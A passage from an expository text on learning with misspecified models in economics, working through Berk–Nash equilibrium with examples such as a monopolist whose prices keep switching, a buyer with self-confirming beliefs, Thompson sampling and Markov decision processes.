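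These results do not apply directly to the overconfident worker, who has a continuous range of efforts. A slight change in her belief always changes her effort slightly, so no single effort is optimal under all nearby beliefs. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) uses a different test for continuous actions, in a related model where the noise affects the external condition and the agent's beliefs are normal. The test is which way the data move a belief that is slightly above or below a candidate limit. The candidate is a possible limit if the data move the belief back toward it from both sides. If they move the belief further away, the agent never settles there, because random fluctuations dislodge it. Beliefs in this model converge with probability one, but the limit can depend on the agent's early observations.

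### A martingale for a misspecified agent

Doob's argument for convergence fails for a misspecified agent because its posterior is not a martingale under the true distribution. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii partly restore the argument by studying a power of the posterior odds.

In the example of the fair coin with hypotheses 0.6 and 0.3, each head halves the odds in favour of 0.3 over 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 1.75. If the true bias were 0.6, these factors would average exactly 1. For a fair coin they average 1.125, so the expected odds in favour of the worse hypothesis grow by 12.5 per cent per flip, even though the odds themselves almost certainly go to zero. This happens because a few runs with very large odds dominate the expected value.

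Taking the fourth root of the odds makes those runs matter less. A head now multiplies the quantity by 0.841 and a tail by 1.150, which averages 0.996. A positive quantity whose expected value never rises has a chance of at most 1/K of ever reaching K times its starting value. For the odds in favour of 0.3 to rise 10,000-fold, their fourth root must rise tenfold, so the chance of this ever happening is at most one in ten. For every pair of hypotheses where one fits better, raising the odds in favour of the worse one to some small enough power gives the same kind of bound. Grünwald and van Ommen's argument for tempering uses the same inequality, but their agent uses the power in its update rule, while here it appears only in the proof.

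For an agent that acts, Frick and colleagues require the same power to work for every action the agent takes when its belief is near a given one. If one hypothesis then beats all the others, certainty in that hypothesis is locally stable. Fudenberg and colleagues use a version of this argument to show that an agent in a uniformly strict equilibrium seldom leaves it.

The method also covers cases in which the agent learns ever more slowly. Suppose a student's talent is either 0.3 or 0.5, and a test on which she spends effort a goes well with probability 0.3 + talent × a. She believes that her chance of success without effort is 0.29 instead of 0.3. Tests are useful only for learning about her talent, so she puts less effort into them as she becomes more certain of it. When she is certain, she makes no effort, and both hypotheses predict a success rate of 0.29. Certainty in either hypothesis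 is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief, and we cannot tell which will last by comparing divergences at the equilibrium.

When she is nearly certain of her talent, her effort is small but positive. Suppose her talent is 0.3 and her effort is 0.02. The test then goes well with probability 0.306, while the hypothesis of low talent predicts 0.296 and that of high talent predicts 0.300. The false hypothesis of high talent fits better because it accounts for some of the successes that she cannot otherwise explain. This happens at any effort below 0.05, so she can't remain nearly certain of the truth. According to Esponda and Pouzo, examples of this kind end with certainty in the highest talent, whatever the truth is. A smaller initial mistake doesn't change this result, since her effort still falls to the level at which the evidence misleads her.

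Frick and colleagues also give conditions for convergence from every starting belief. They discard each hypothesis that fits worse than another hypothesis at every action the agent might still take, find which actions the agent could take given the remaining hypotheses, and repeat. The shrinking ranges for the overconfident worker follow the same idea.

### Two workers who affect each other

In a game, each player has their own hypotheses, and the data depend on what everyone does. A profile of strategies is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal under a belief over those of their hypotheses that best fit the data all the players produce. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the hypotheses include the truth and the data determine a single hypothesis, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds optimally to what the others actually do.

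Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin extend the overconfidence model to two workers. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo present, the efforts a₁ and a₂ enter each worker's output as

output = (ability + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) · θ + noise,

so each worker's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose again that the true ability and return are 1, and that effort costs 1.5a². If both workers knew the truth, each would choose an effort of 0.5. If one believes that ability is 2 while the other keeps to 0.5, the overconfident worker settles at 0.333. If both are overconfident, each settles at about 0.256. A worker who cuts back makes effort less worthwhile for the other, and the lower total effort also makes both of them more pessimistic about the return.

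Overconfidence is harmful in this version, but Ba and Gindin find that it can help in others. Workers who benefit from each other's effort tend to work too little, because each ignores the gain to the other. If a little overconfidence makes them work harder, both can end up better off.

Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto study players who see a shared output but not each other's actions. Both players are certain of a wrong value for one feature of the environment, such as ability, while they learn about another, such as the return. In the basic case, each player assumes that the other holds the same beliefs, works out the equilibrium under those beliefs, and uses it to infer the other's action. An error about the return therefore also distorts a player's estimate of the other's action, which affects how the player interprets the next output. Esponda and Pouzo report that, under some technical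 conditions, the probability that the players' beliefs stay close to the true return is zero, even if the initial mistake is arbitrarily small.

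## A seller with the wrong demand curve whose prices never settle

The overconfident worker adjusts her effort by less each time until it settles at 0.618. An agent with a wrong model can instead keep changing its behaviour forever. Yaw Nyarko published an example in 1991 in which a monopolist misjudges demand, and Esponda and Pouzo work through a version of it.

In each period, the monopolist charges a price of either 2 or 10 and sees how many units it sells. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller doesn't know these averages. It assumes that average sales fall along a straight line,

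average sales = α − β · price,

and that the noise around the line is normal with variance 1. The straight line does no harm here, because there is a line through any two points. This one has an intercept α of 42 and a slope β of 4. The seller's mistake is to consider only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. Its prior covers all combinations in these ranges, and in each period it charges the price with the higher expected revenue.

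### Each price makes the other look better

Suppose the seller always charges 2. The only line in its class that predicts sales of 34 at that price has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. That line also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller comes to believe it should raise the price.

Now suppose the seller always charges 10. Many lines, with slopes from 3.1 to 3.5, predict sales of 2 units at that price. At a price of 2, they predict sales of 26.8 to 30 units and revenue of about 54 to 60, compared with 20 at a price of 10. The seller comes to believe it should cut the price.

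Neither price is a Berk–Nash equilibrium when the seller charges it all the time, so by the theorem in the previous section the price can never settle. The earlier seller, with prices from 3 to 7, had an equilibrium price, but random swings in its beliefs kept moving it away from that price. This seller keeps switching because the data from either price push it towards the other. If its class included the true line, its price would converge to the best one, as Nyarko showed.

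An equilibrium must therefore involve both prices. Let σ be the share of periods in which the seller charges 10. The average divergence of a line from the truth is

K = ½(1 − σ)(34 − α + 2β)² + ½σ(2 − α + 10β)².

When σ is small, the best-fitting line has the highest allowed intercept, 40, and a slope of β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ). The seller is indifferent between prices 2 and 10 if 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), which simplifies to α = 12β. With an intercept of 40, this requires a slope of 10/3, which the formula for β gives when σ = 1/36.

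| Share of periods at price 10 | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 | 68 |
| 1/100 | 40 − 3.16 × price | 67.4 | 83.9 | 67.5 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/16 | 40 − 3.5 × price | 66 | 50 | 65 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5 × price | 64 | 40 | 44 |

The seller prefers the low price when the share is above 1/36 and the high price when it is below, so this is the only equilibrium. It earns the seller 66.7 per period on average, about 2 per cent less than the 68 from always charging 2.

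A different hypothesis class can make the loss much larger. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) keep the true demand but give the seller the ranges from Nyarko's original example, with intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 1.5 to 2.5. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 three quarters of the time and earns 32 on average.

### What a mixed equilibrium means for a seller that never randomizes

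One interpretation of 1/36 is the long-run share of periods in which the seller charges 10. The seller has no reason to randomize, since it strictly prefers one of the prices in almost every period. Suppose it has charged 10 in exactly 10 of the first 360 periods. Ignoring the noise in sales, it is now indifferent between the prices. Charging 10 once more raises the share above 1/36, and it then takes 35 periods at the low price to bring the share back. Noise makes the gaps between periods at 10 irregular, but they still average 36 periods.

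The other interpretation adds a small random shock to the payoff from each price in each period, such as a varying cost of changing the labels. The seller sees the shocks before it chooses, so it still doesn't randomize, but its choices look random to anyone who can't see the shocks. Its probability of charging 10 now changes smoothly with its belief instead of jumping from 0 to 1. If the difference between the two shocks is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the equilibrium probability is 3.1 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 2.8 per cent, which is very close to 1/36. In general, as the shocks shrink, any limit of these equilibria is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium.

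A Berk–Nash equilibrium requires a single belief under which all the agent's actions are optimal. An agent whose beliefs keep changing may take different actions under different beliefs, so the long-run frequencies of its actions may not meet this requirement, though this seller's do.

An agent watches a fair coin but assumes the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Before each flip, it can bet on heads or tails, with a prize of 1 for a correct bet, or take a sure 0.6. It bets on heads only if its weight on 0.75 is at least 0.7, and on tails only if that weight is at most 0.3. No single belief makes both bets optimal, but the agent's belief keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, as in the earlier coin example, so it makes each bet infinitely often.

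A generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium is a distribution over actions in which each action with positive probability is optimal under some belief over the best-fitting hypotheses. The belief can differ from one action to another. Any mixture of the two bets qualifies. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) proves that if an agent's action frequencies converge, the limit is a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium. The bettor's frequencies do not converge, because a random walk without drift can have spent almost all of the elapsed time on one side.

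For an agent that maximizes its immediate payoff, the generalized and ordinary definitions coincide if all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions it takes. The seller meets this condition because every mixture of the two prices has a single best-fitting line. A patient seller might sometimes charge a price just to learn from it, but if its frequencies converge, they must also converge to 1/36.

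### Following the frequencies through time

None of this shows that the seller's frequencies converge. To find out whether they do, Esponda and colleagues track only the frequencies. They don't need to track the agent's beliefs separately, because past frequencies largely determine current beliefs.

A version of Berk's theorem shows that the agent's belief concentrates on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as the best one, given how often it has taken each action so far, even if those frequencies never settle. A worse hypothesis can keep some weight if the difference in fit between it and a better one shrinks to zero as the frequencies change.

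The next step is to write down how the frequencies change. If σₜ is the share of periods at price 10 after t periods, then

σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (1/(t + 1)) · (x − σₜ),

where x is 1 if the seller charges 10 in the next period and 0 if it charges 2. Since the choice depends on the belief, and the belief depends approximately on σₜ, the share's next change depends approximately on the share alone.

The steps get smaller as t grows, so Esponda and colleagues use a clock that advances by 1/t in period t. During one unit on this clock, the total number of periods grows by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 100 to 272. Measured this way, the share moves almost smoothly, with a velocity equal to the best response minus the current share:

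- Below 1/36, the seller charges 10, and the share rises at rate 1 − σ.
- Above 1/36, it charges 2, and the share falls at rate σ.
- At exactly 1/36, either price is optimal, and any velocity between these two is possible.

An ordinary differential equation gives one velocity at each point, but this rule allows a set of velocities at 1/36, which makes it a differential inclusion. Esponda and colleagues prove that, over any fixed stretch of the new clock, the actual frequencies stay arbitrarily close to some solution of the inclusion once the process has run long enough.

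In all solutions for the seller, the share of periods in which it charges 10 approaches 1/36. For example, a seller that charged 10 in each of its first 100 periods would then charge 2 until around period 3,600, when the share has fallen to 100/3,600. A seller that charged 2 in its first 3,500 periods would then charge 10 for about 100 periods.

The actual frequencies follow a given solution only for a finite time and might then drift to another. Such drifts could gradually carry them away from the equilibrium unless every solution comes close to it within the same amount of time, wherever it starts. The seller's solutions meet this condition, so with probability one the share of periods in which the seller charges 10 converges to 1/36, even though its price never converges.

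The frequencies of the seller's prices converge because the more often it charges one price, the better the other looks. The overconfident worker's actions are instead self-reinforcing, since working less makes her more pessimistic about the return to effort, so she works even less. Esponda and colleagues show that in self-reinforcing problems with finitely many actions and a single unknown number, the actions themselves converge to a pure equilibrium. The proof requires that every mixture of actions have a unique best-fitting value of that number, and that every pure equilibrium remain optimal when the action frequencies change slightly.

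If there is a single unknown number and a unique best fit, beliefs converge with probability one even without reinforcement, provided that only finitely many beliefs can occur in equilibrium. This is because beliefs move along a line according to a fixed rule, so they can't cycle. They can still converge to different values. In one example, the agent takes action 1 if it believes the unknown number is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 0 otherwise. The best-fitting value equals the share of periods in which it takes action 1. The equilibrium beliefs are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but the agent never settles at 1/3 because beliefs just below it move towards 0 and beliefs just above it move towards 2/3.

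With three actions, even the frequencies of the actions can fail to converge. Esponda and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly believes its actions don't affect what it observes. Taking mostly the first action leads it to prefer the second, taking mostly the second leads it to prefer the third, and taking mostly the third leads it to prefer the first again. In the only equilibrium, the agent takes each action a third of the time, but any deviation from this grows. With probability one, the frequencies follow a cycle in which each lap takes longer than the last by a constant factor.

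### A bound that holds when nothing converges

A differential inclusion is hard to solve when there are many actions. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a less precise prediction that is easier to calculate. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief over the hypotheses that best fit data generated by actions in the set. An action is Berk–Nash rationalizable if it is in the largest self-justified set. With probability one, this set contains every action that the agent takes, or comes arbitrarily close to taking, infinitely often.

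One can find the set by elimination:

1. Start with all the actions.
2. Find the best-fitting hypotheses for every possible mixture of the remaining actions.
3. Keep the actions that are optimal under some belief over the best-fitting hypotheses for one of these mixtures.
4. Repeat until no more actions drop out.

In the seller's case, the procedure eliminates neither price, because data from the low price alone make 10 optimal and data from the high price alone make 2 optimal. That is to be expected, since the seller charges both prices infinitely often. But this result only places the seller's average revenue between 20 and 68, while the differential inclusion gives 66.7.

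The procedure is more useful when the seller has more prices to choose from. If the seller could also charge 12, that price would drop out in the first round, because every line in its class predicts more revenue at 10. If it could charge 6, where the true line gives average sales of 18, both 2 and 10 would drop out in the first round, because every line in the class predicts more revenue at 6. The seller's price would then converge to 6 and it would earn an average of 108, although its demand line would still be wrong. The endless switching therefore depends on which prices are available as well as on the wrong model.

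Elimination takes more rounds for the overconfident worker. The earlier proof used this procedure to narrow her possible efforts from between 0 and 3 to the single value 0.618. When only one action remains, as in her case, the agent's actions converge to it with probability one.

The definition also applies to games, where the data depend on every player's actions. If the players' models are correct, every Berk–Nash rationalizable action is also rationalizable in the usual sense, meaning that players who reason about each other's rationality could choose it. In two-player games the two conditions are equivalent.

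### Would the seller notice?

A seller that looked only at its revenue would see nothing wrong. In equilibrium, it expects to earn 66.7 per period, and on average it does. Changing the slope of the line changes predicted sales in proportion to the price, so at the best-fitting slope, the errors in predicted sales, each multiplied by its price, average out to zero. These products are the errors in predicted revenue, so expected and average revenue match.

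The seller expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high price of 10, but sells 34 and 2. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, as the seller believes, sales at the high price are typically almost five standard deviations below what it expects. Its best-fitting line gives a probability of about one in 650,000 to selling 2 units or fewer at that price, yet this happens about half the time.

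A statistician would reject the model after a few such periods. The Bayesian seller keeps it because Bayes' rule only compares the lines in its class with one another, and every line that nearly fits sales at the low price overestimates sales at the high price. The true line's log-likelihood would exceed that of the best-fitting line in the class by about 0.52 nats per period, enough for odds of about 10²² to one after 100 periods, but the true line has a prior weight of zero, so its weight stays at zero.

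### Which wrong models survive competition

Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that under standard Bayesian theory every misspecification lasts forever, so they let models compete. In each generation, agents inherit a model, fit it to the previous generation's data, and choose the action that looks best. Models whose users earn more become more common, for example because new sellers imitate successful ones. If everyone has the same model, the steady states are the Berk–Nash equilibria in the generalized sense.

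A few agents may switch to a larger model that includes the old one. The equilibrium resists this mutation if, for a small enough share of mutants, behaviour returns to where it was. A larger model that fits the equilibrium data no better than the old one can't displace it, because its users have no new reason to act differently. A larger model that fits better spreads through such a mutation only if it also leads to better actions.

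Suppose some sellers in the original example allow intercepts up to 40.3. When they fit their model to the equilibrium data, they choose an intercept of 40.3 and a slope of 3.43. At those values the low price looks better, so they always charge 2 and earn 68, while the others average 66.7. The larger model therefore spreads. It is still wrong, and in its own equilibrium sellers still switch prices, but they charge 10 only about one period in 58 and average 67.2.

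The result reverses in a case Fudenberg and Lanzani consider, where the seller's original model allows slopes only up to 10/3 instead of 3.5. This seller has many equilibria, with shares of periods at the high price between 1/36 and 1/8. At a share of 1/36, mutants who allow a slightly wider range of intercepts and slopes mainly raise the intercept, because the old model's main error was to underpredict demand at the low price. The higher intercept makes a price of 10 look better to them, so they earn 20 per period and die out. The old model survives because a slight improvement on it makes its users worse off. Equilibria with more than about 3 per cent of periods at the high price don't survive, because there the mutants mainly make the line steeper and correctly choose a price of 2.

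Giving up a whole assumption can also backfire. In another of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, people face a progressive income tax but assume everyone pays a constant rate, so they work too much. Some drop this assumption and let the rate vary with income. But all their data come from incomes near the threshold of a much higher tax bracket, so they conclude the rate rises steeply everywhere. They then work so little that they are worse off than before, and the simpler model survives.

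A mutation can change behaviour even if the agents who adopt it do badly, because others learn from their data. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's example, doctors who saw a similarity between morning sickness and insomnia prescribed thalidomide, a sleeping drug, to pregnant women, with terrible consequences for their babies. The disaster also revealed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, which led to its successful use against myeloma, a cancer. Doctors could adopt that treatment without believing that morning sickness is similar to insomnia.

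Fudenberg and Lanzani assume that agents enlarge their models only slightly or drop one assumption at a time. They cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel that gives this some support. Participants who saw evidence they couldn't explain made small adjustments and typically didn't arrive at the correct model.

A lone seller could never lose by learning the true demand line, because knowing it leads to the best price. In games, learning the truth can hurt a player because other players respond. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies two groups with different models whose members meet in pairs to play a game. Each model spreads according to how much its users earn. A wrong belief can help a player by serving as a commitment. For example, a firm that overestimates the benefit of high output may produce so much that a well-informed rival cuts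 back.

One model that can invade a population of correctly specified players resembles an illusion of control. Its users believe the outcome depends only on their own strategy, and they learn from data which strategy works best. Against correctly specified opponents, they end up with the best strategy they could have committed to in advance, whichever of several possible games they are playing. A player with a fixed wrong belief can't adapt to the game in this way. He and Libgober prove that, under certain conditions, only misspecified models that allow learning can displace the correct one.

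Learning also makes a model's success depend on how common it is, so a wrong model may fail when a few people try it but succeed once most people use it. He and Libgober describe pairs of models where users of model A do better against every type of opponent when A is dominant, but users of model B do better on average when B is dominant. This happens because matches between two users of B can produce data that lead them to more profitable beliefs than matches with users of A would. It couldn't happen if beliefs were fixed.

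A single agent might also doubt its own model. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models persist when an agent also entertains alternatives. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, an agent fears that its class of models excludes the truth and hedges against this, but worries less when its models explain the data well. It may end up maximizing expected payoff as usual or preparing for the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied. Changes in its concern can also make its behaviour cycle, and Lanzani applies this to cycles in monetary policy.

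## A buyer whose offers never reveal the mistake

The seller in the previous section had evidence against its model because it sold 2 units at the high price, not the 6.7 it expected. In 2008 Ignacio Esponda described a buyer whose wrong model fits everything the buyer sees. Esponda and Pouzo present the general version, but a simple case shows how it works.

In each period, the buyer makes an offer for an item, and the item's owner accepts if the offer is at least what the item is worth to them. Owners' values range evenly from 0 to 1, and every item is worth 0.3 more to the buyer than to its owner. A higher offer therefore attracts better items as well as more of them. If the buyer offers a, a share a of owners accept, and their items are worth a/2 + 0.3 to the buyer on average. The buyer's average profit is

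a · (a/2 + 0.3 − a) = 0.3a − a²/2.

The best offer is 0.3, which earns 0.045 per period.

The buyer knows how often owners accept each offer, but it assumes that an item's value is unrelated to the price its owner would take. It considers every possible distribution of values, and under each one, the items it buys have the same distribution of values whatever it offers. If it believes the average value is v, it expects a profit of a(v − a) from an offer of a, so it offers v/2.

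Suppose the buyer starts with the best offer, 0.3. Its purchases are worth 0.45 on average, so it cuts its offer to 0.225. The owners of the better items now refuse, so the average value of its purchases falls to 0.4125, and it cuts its offer again. It stops changing its offer only at 0.2, where its purchases are worth 0.4 on average. It then earns 0.04 per period, 11 per cent less than it would with an offer of 0.3.

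At this offer, nothing contradicts the buyer's model. A fifth of owners accept, its purchases are worth between 0.3 and 0.5, and its average profit is 0.04, all as it predicted. Its only mistakes are about offers it doesn't make. For example, it thinks offering 0.3 would cut its profit to 0.03.

Showing the buyer the value of every item, including those it failed to buy, would not help. The buyer would correctly conclude that the average item is worth 0.8. It would then offer 0.4, which is too much, and again earn 0.04.

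### Beliefs that match everything the agent sees

The buyer's belief is self-confirming. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993, and Formenti (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, 2026) credits Battigalli with the same idea in 1987. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs match everything the player observes when everyone follows their strategies. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

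For a single agent, an action a is self-confirming if it is optimal under a belief that gives weight only to hypotheses θ with

K(θ, a) = 0,

where K is the KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth when the agent takes that action. No divergence is below zero, so every self-confirming action is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The overconfident worker's effort of 0.618 is self-confirming, because the return she believes in fully explains her output. The seller's mixture of prices is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but isn't self-confirming, because none of its demand lines fits sales at both prices.

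Whether a belief is self-confirming also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the buyer saw the minimum price each owner would accept. Even among the items it bought at 0.2, those with higher minimum prices would be more valuable. The buyer's hypotheses can't represent this pattern, so its best-fitting belief and its offer would stay the same, but the belief would no longer match the data.

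### An untried option and an excluded one

An agent can hold a self-confirming but false belief even if its hypothesis class contains the truth. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which always pays 0.5, and a risky one, which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The agent knows what the safe option pays but considers two success rates for the risky one, 0.7 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.2 with a weight of 0.9. It therefore expects the risky option to pay 0.25. It always takes the safe option, learns nothing about the risky one, and earns 0.2 less per period on average than it could.

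A few trials would correct this. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 3.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.375. If someone made the agent try the risky arm ten times and seven tries succeeded, the weight on 0.7 would rise from 0.1 to 0.97. The agent would then expect a payoff of 0.69 and keep choosing the risky arm.

Now suppose the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 0.4 and nothing higher. It also takes the safe arm and sees nothing that contradicts its belief. But trials of the other arm make it certain that the success rate is 0.4, the best fit among the rates it considers, and it goes back to the safe arm. The agent gives the true rate no prior weight, just as the seller gives none to the true demand line, so more trials can't change its choice.

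The buyer's problem is also of this second kind, because value doesn't depend on the offer under any of its hypotheses. Suppose an adviser made the buyer offer 0.3 in a tenth of all periods. Those offers would earn 0.045 on average instead of the 0.03 the buyer expects. But the buyer would treat all its purchases as draws from one distribution, so its usual offer would rise only from 0.2 to about 0.204.

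### What a patient agent would try

Let δ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today, so that a patient agent has a δ close to 1. For the first of the two agents above, trying the risky arm once lowers expected payoff by 0.25, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the arm is better by 0.2 in every later period. Even if a single trial revealed whether the arm is better, it would be worthwhile only if δ were above about 0.93.

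The agent that rules out success rates above 0.4 never finds a trial worthwhile, however patient it is. All its hypotheses imply that the safe arm is better, so no result would change its choice. The buyer offering 0.2 also sees no point in experimenting, because it is already certain of the distribution of values and thinks that every offer draws from it.

Patience doesn't change which actions can be steady states if all the best-fitting hypotheses predict the same outcomes for the actions the agent keeps taking. Esponda and Pouzo call this condition weak identification. The hypotheses may still differ in their predictions for other actions. For example, while the first agent takes the safe arm, one hypothesis can give the risky arm a success rate of 0.2 and another 0.7. Full identification requires the same predictions for every action.

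Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, turn the argument into an inequality that includes the value of an experiment. Let μ be the agent's belief, which doesn't change while it takes action a, and W(μ) the value of continuing with that belief. If a patient agent keeps taking a instead of b, then

payoff(a) + δW(μ) ≥ payoff(b) + δE[W(μ′)],

where μ′ is its belief after trying b. E[W(μ′)] is at least W(μ), because an agent can always ignore what it learns. So even if the agent sees some value in trying b, it must expect an immediate payoff from a that is at least as high as the one from b.

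Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack showed in 2017 that a patient agent with a misspecified model may keep experimenting forever in an environment where an impatient one would reach a steady state.

In a small example, a left arm and a right arm each pay 1 or nothing, and a safe arm always pays 0.6. The agent believes that either the left or the right arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In fact, both succeed 40 per cent of the time. If the agent starts with equal weights on the two possibilities and cares only about the immediate payoff, it expects 0.5 from either risky arm, so it takes the safe arm forever. If it initially favours one of the risky arms, that arm's failures eventually bring the agent's weights back to one half each, and it switches to the safe arm for good.

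For a patient agent with equal weights, one trial lowers the immediate expected payoff by 0.1. Whatever the result, the agent will then be 80 per cent sure which arm is better and expect 0.68 from that arm, 0.08 more than from the safe arm, in every later period. The trial is therefore worthwhile if δ is above 0.56. The agent then stays with the arm it favours until failures bring the weights back to one half each, when it experiments again. Its belief never settles, and it earns 0.4 per period while the impatient agent earns 0.6. The result on steady states doesn't apply because, if the agent uses both arms equally often, its two hypotheses fit equally well but disagree about both arms, which violates weak identification.

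### Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis

The value of an experiment is often too difficult to calculate. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids the calculation. In each period, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore experiments more when it is less certain. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what happens with two actions and two hypotheses that may both be wrong.

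If both hypotheses recommend the same arm, the agent always takes it. If they recommend different arms, the outcome depends on which hypothesis the data from each arm favour on average. The previous example, without its safe arm, can produce all three possibilities:

| True success rates (left, right) | Data from the left arm favour | Data from the right arm favour | Regime | Long-run behaviour |
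|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 | "left is better" | "right is better" | Self-confirming | Settles on one arm, which may be either |
| 0.6, 0.3 | "left is better" | "left is better" | Uniform dominance | Settles on the left arm |
| 0.4, 0.4 | "right is better" | "left is better" | Self-defeating | Never settles |

In the self-confirming regime, early luck decides where the agent ends up. Dai and colleagues show how to calculate the probability of each outcome. From any belief, the probability of settling on the left arm must equal its average over the beliefs that the agent might hold after the next observation. It also approaches one as the agent becomes certain of "left is better" and zero as it becomes certain of the opposite. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 and equal starting weights, the agent settles on the worse left arm with a probability of about 31 per cent. If it starts with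 a weight of 0.8 on "left is better", this rises to about 49 per cent. (An appendix to the paper gives a simpler formula for this probability, but that formula actually gives the belief at which the evidence balances on average, which is 2/3 in this example.)

In the self-defeating regime, the agent's belief keeps moving, but the share of time it spends near each value converges. With success rates of 0.4 for both arms, the agent is more than 90 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses about 60 per cent of the time, and more data do not change this share.

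Dai and colleagues apply their results to a seller that is certain of the wrong slope for its demand line. Suppose the seller believes that it loses one sale for each unit it adds to the price, and that the intercept is either 8 or 12. The best price is 4 if the intercept is 8, and 6 if it is 12. If true average sales are 15 − 2 × price, the seller sells 7 units at a price of 4, which is closer to the 8 predicted by the high intercept than to the 4 predicted by the low one. At a price of 6 it sells 3, which is closer to the low intercept's 2 than to the high one's 6. Sales at each price therefore support the intercept for which the other price is best, so the seller keeps switching.

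If true average sales are instead 7.5 − 0.5 × price, charging either price produces evidence that it is the better price. The seller therefore settles on one of them, earning revenue of 27 per period at a price of 6 but only 22 at a price of 4. In general, the endless switching can occur only if the seller underestimates how sensitive customers are to price, and this kind of lock-in can occur only if the seller overestimates that sensitivity.

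With more than two hypotheses, the agent may discard some and keep switching among the rest. It can keep all of them only if the average evidence from their recommended actions can cancel out. Dai and colleagues calculate that if this evidence points in random directions, the probability that it can cancel out among M hypotheses is 2^(1−M), or one in 512 for ten hypotheses.

### When actions change the situation

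So far, the agent has faced the same choice in every period. In a Markov decision process, its action also affects its next state, such as its wealth or reputation. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Esponda and Pouzo's 2021 paper extends Berk–Nash equilibrium to such processes by weighting a hypothesis's divergence at each combination of state and action by how often that combination occurs. These frequencies must match those the agent's behaviour produces in the long run.

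One of their examples fits a shop whose sales spread by word of mouth. Suppose a sale brings in 1, and advertising, which costs 0.4, guarantees a sale that day. Without advertising, the shop makes a sale with probability 0.8 if it made one the day before and 0.2 if it didn't. The best policy is to advertise only after a day without a sale, which earns about 0.77 a day.

The shop assumes that yesterday's sales don't matter. If it advertised almost every day, its rare days without advertising would nearly always follow a sale. It would make a sale on 80 per cent of those days and conclude that advertising is a waste of money. If it never advertised, it would make a sale only half the time and conclude that advertising is worthwhile. In equilibrium, it advertises on one day in six and believes it has a 60 per cent chance of a sale without advertising. It earns 0.6 a day, no more than if it advertised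 every day.

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes a worker who makes a mistake like the buyer's. She can turn down a job offer and wait for a better one. Workers lose their jobs more often in bad times, when offers are also scarcer, but she assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose good and bad times are equally common. The chance of an offer is 0.8 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, and the chance of losing a job is 0.1 in good times and 0.3 in bad times. The average chance of an offer is 0.6, but in the periods when workers lose their jobs it is only 0.5. She sees whether an offer arrives only when she is out of work, so her estimate is below 0.6 unless she turns down every job. She becomes too pessimistic about future offers and accepts wages that are too low.

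Changing states also weaken the link between learning and equilibrium. In another example from the 2016 version, one of two projects will pay 1 and the other nothing, and an investor considers both equally likely to be the good one. The investor can choose a project, take a safe 2/3, or pay 1/3 for an option. The option leads to one of two situations in the next period, one for each project. In each, the investor can take a safe 2/3 or invest in that project at triple the payoff. The situation that arises is always the one with the bad project, so the tripled investment pays nothing.

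An investor who updates on the situation realizes this in advance. Learning makes the option look worse because it reveals that the investment on offer is the bad one. With δ = 0.9, the option is worth −1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.27, so the investor takes the safe 2/3 now. But in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the investor evaluates every choice under a single fixed belief. An investor whose belief stayed at one half would value the tripled investment at 1.5 and the option at 1.02, and so would buy the option. If δ is above 3/4, no fixed belief makes the safe choice optimal. The safe choice can therefore be a steady state of learning without being an equilibrium, even though the investor's hypotheses include the truth.

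For sufficiently patient agents, the 2016 version therefore adds a condition called exhaustive learning. The agent's limiting belief must be one that it doesn't expect to change, whatever state it imagines being in and whatever action it imagines taking there. A false belief can meet this condition. The 2021 version uses other conditions. If the frequencies of states and actions converge and weak identification holds, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in any of these cases:

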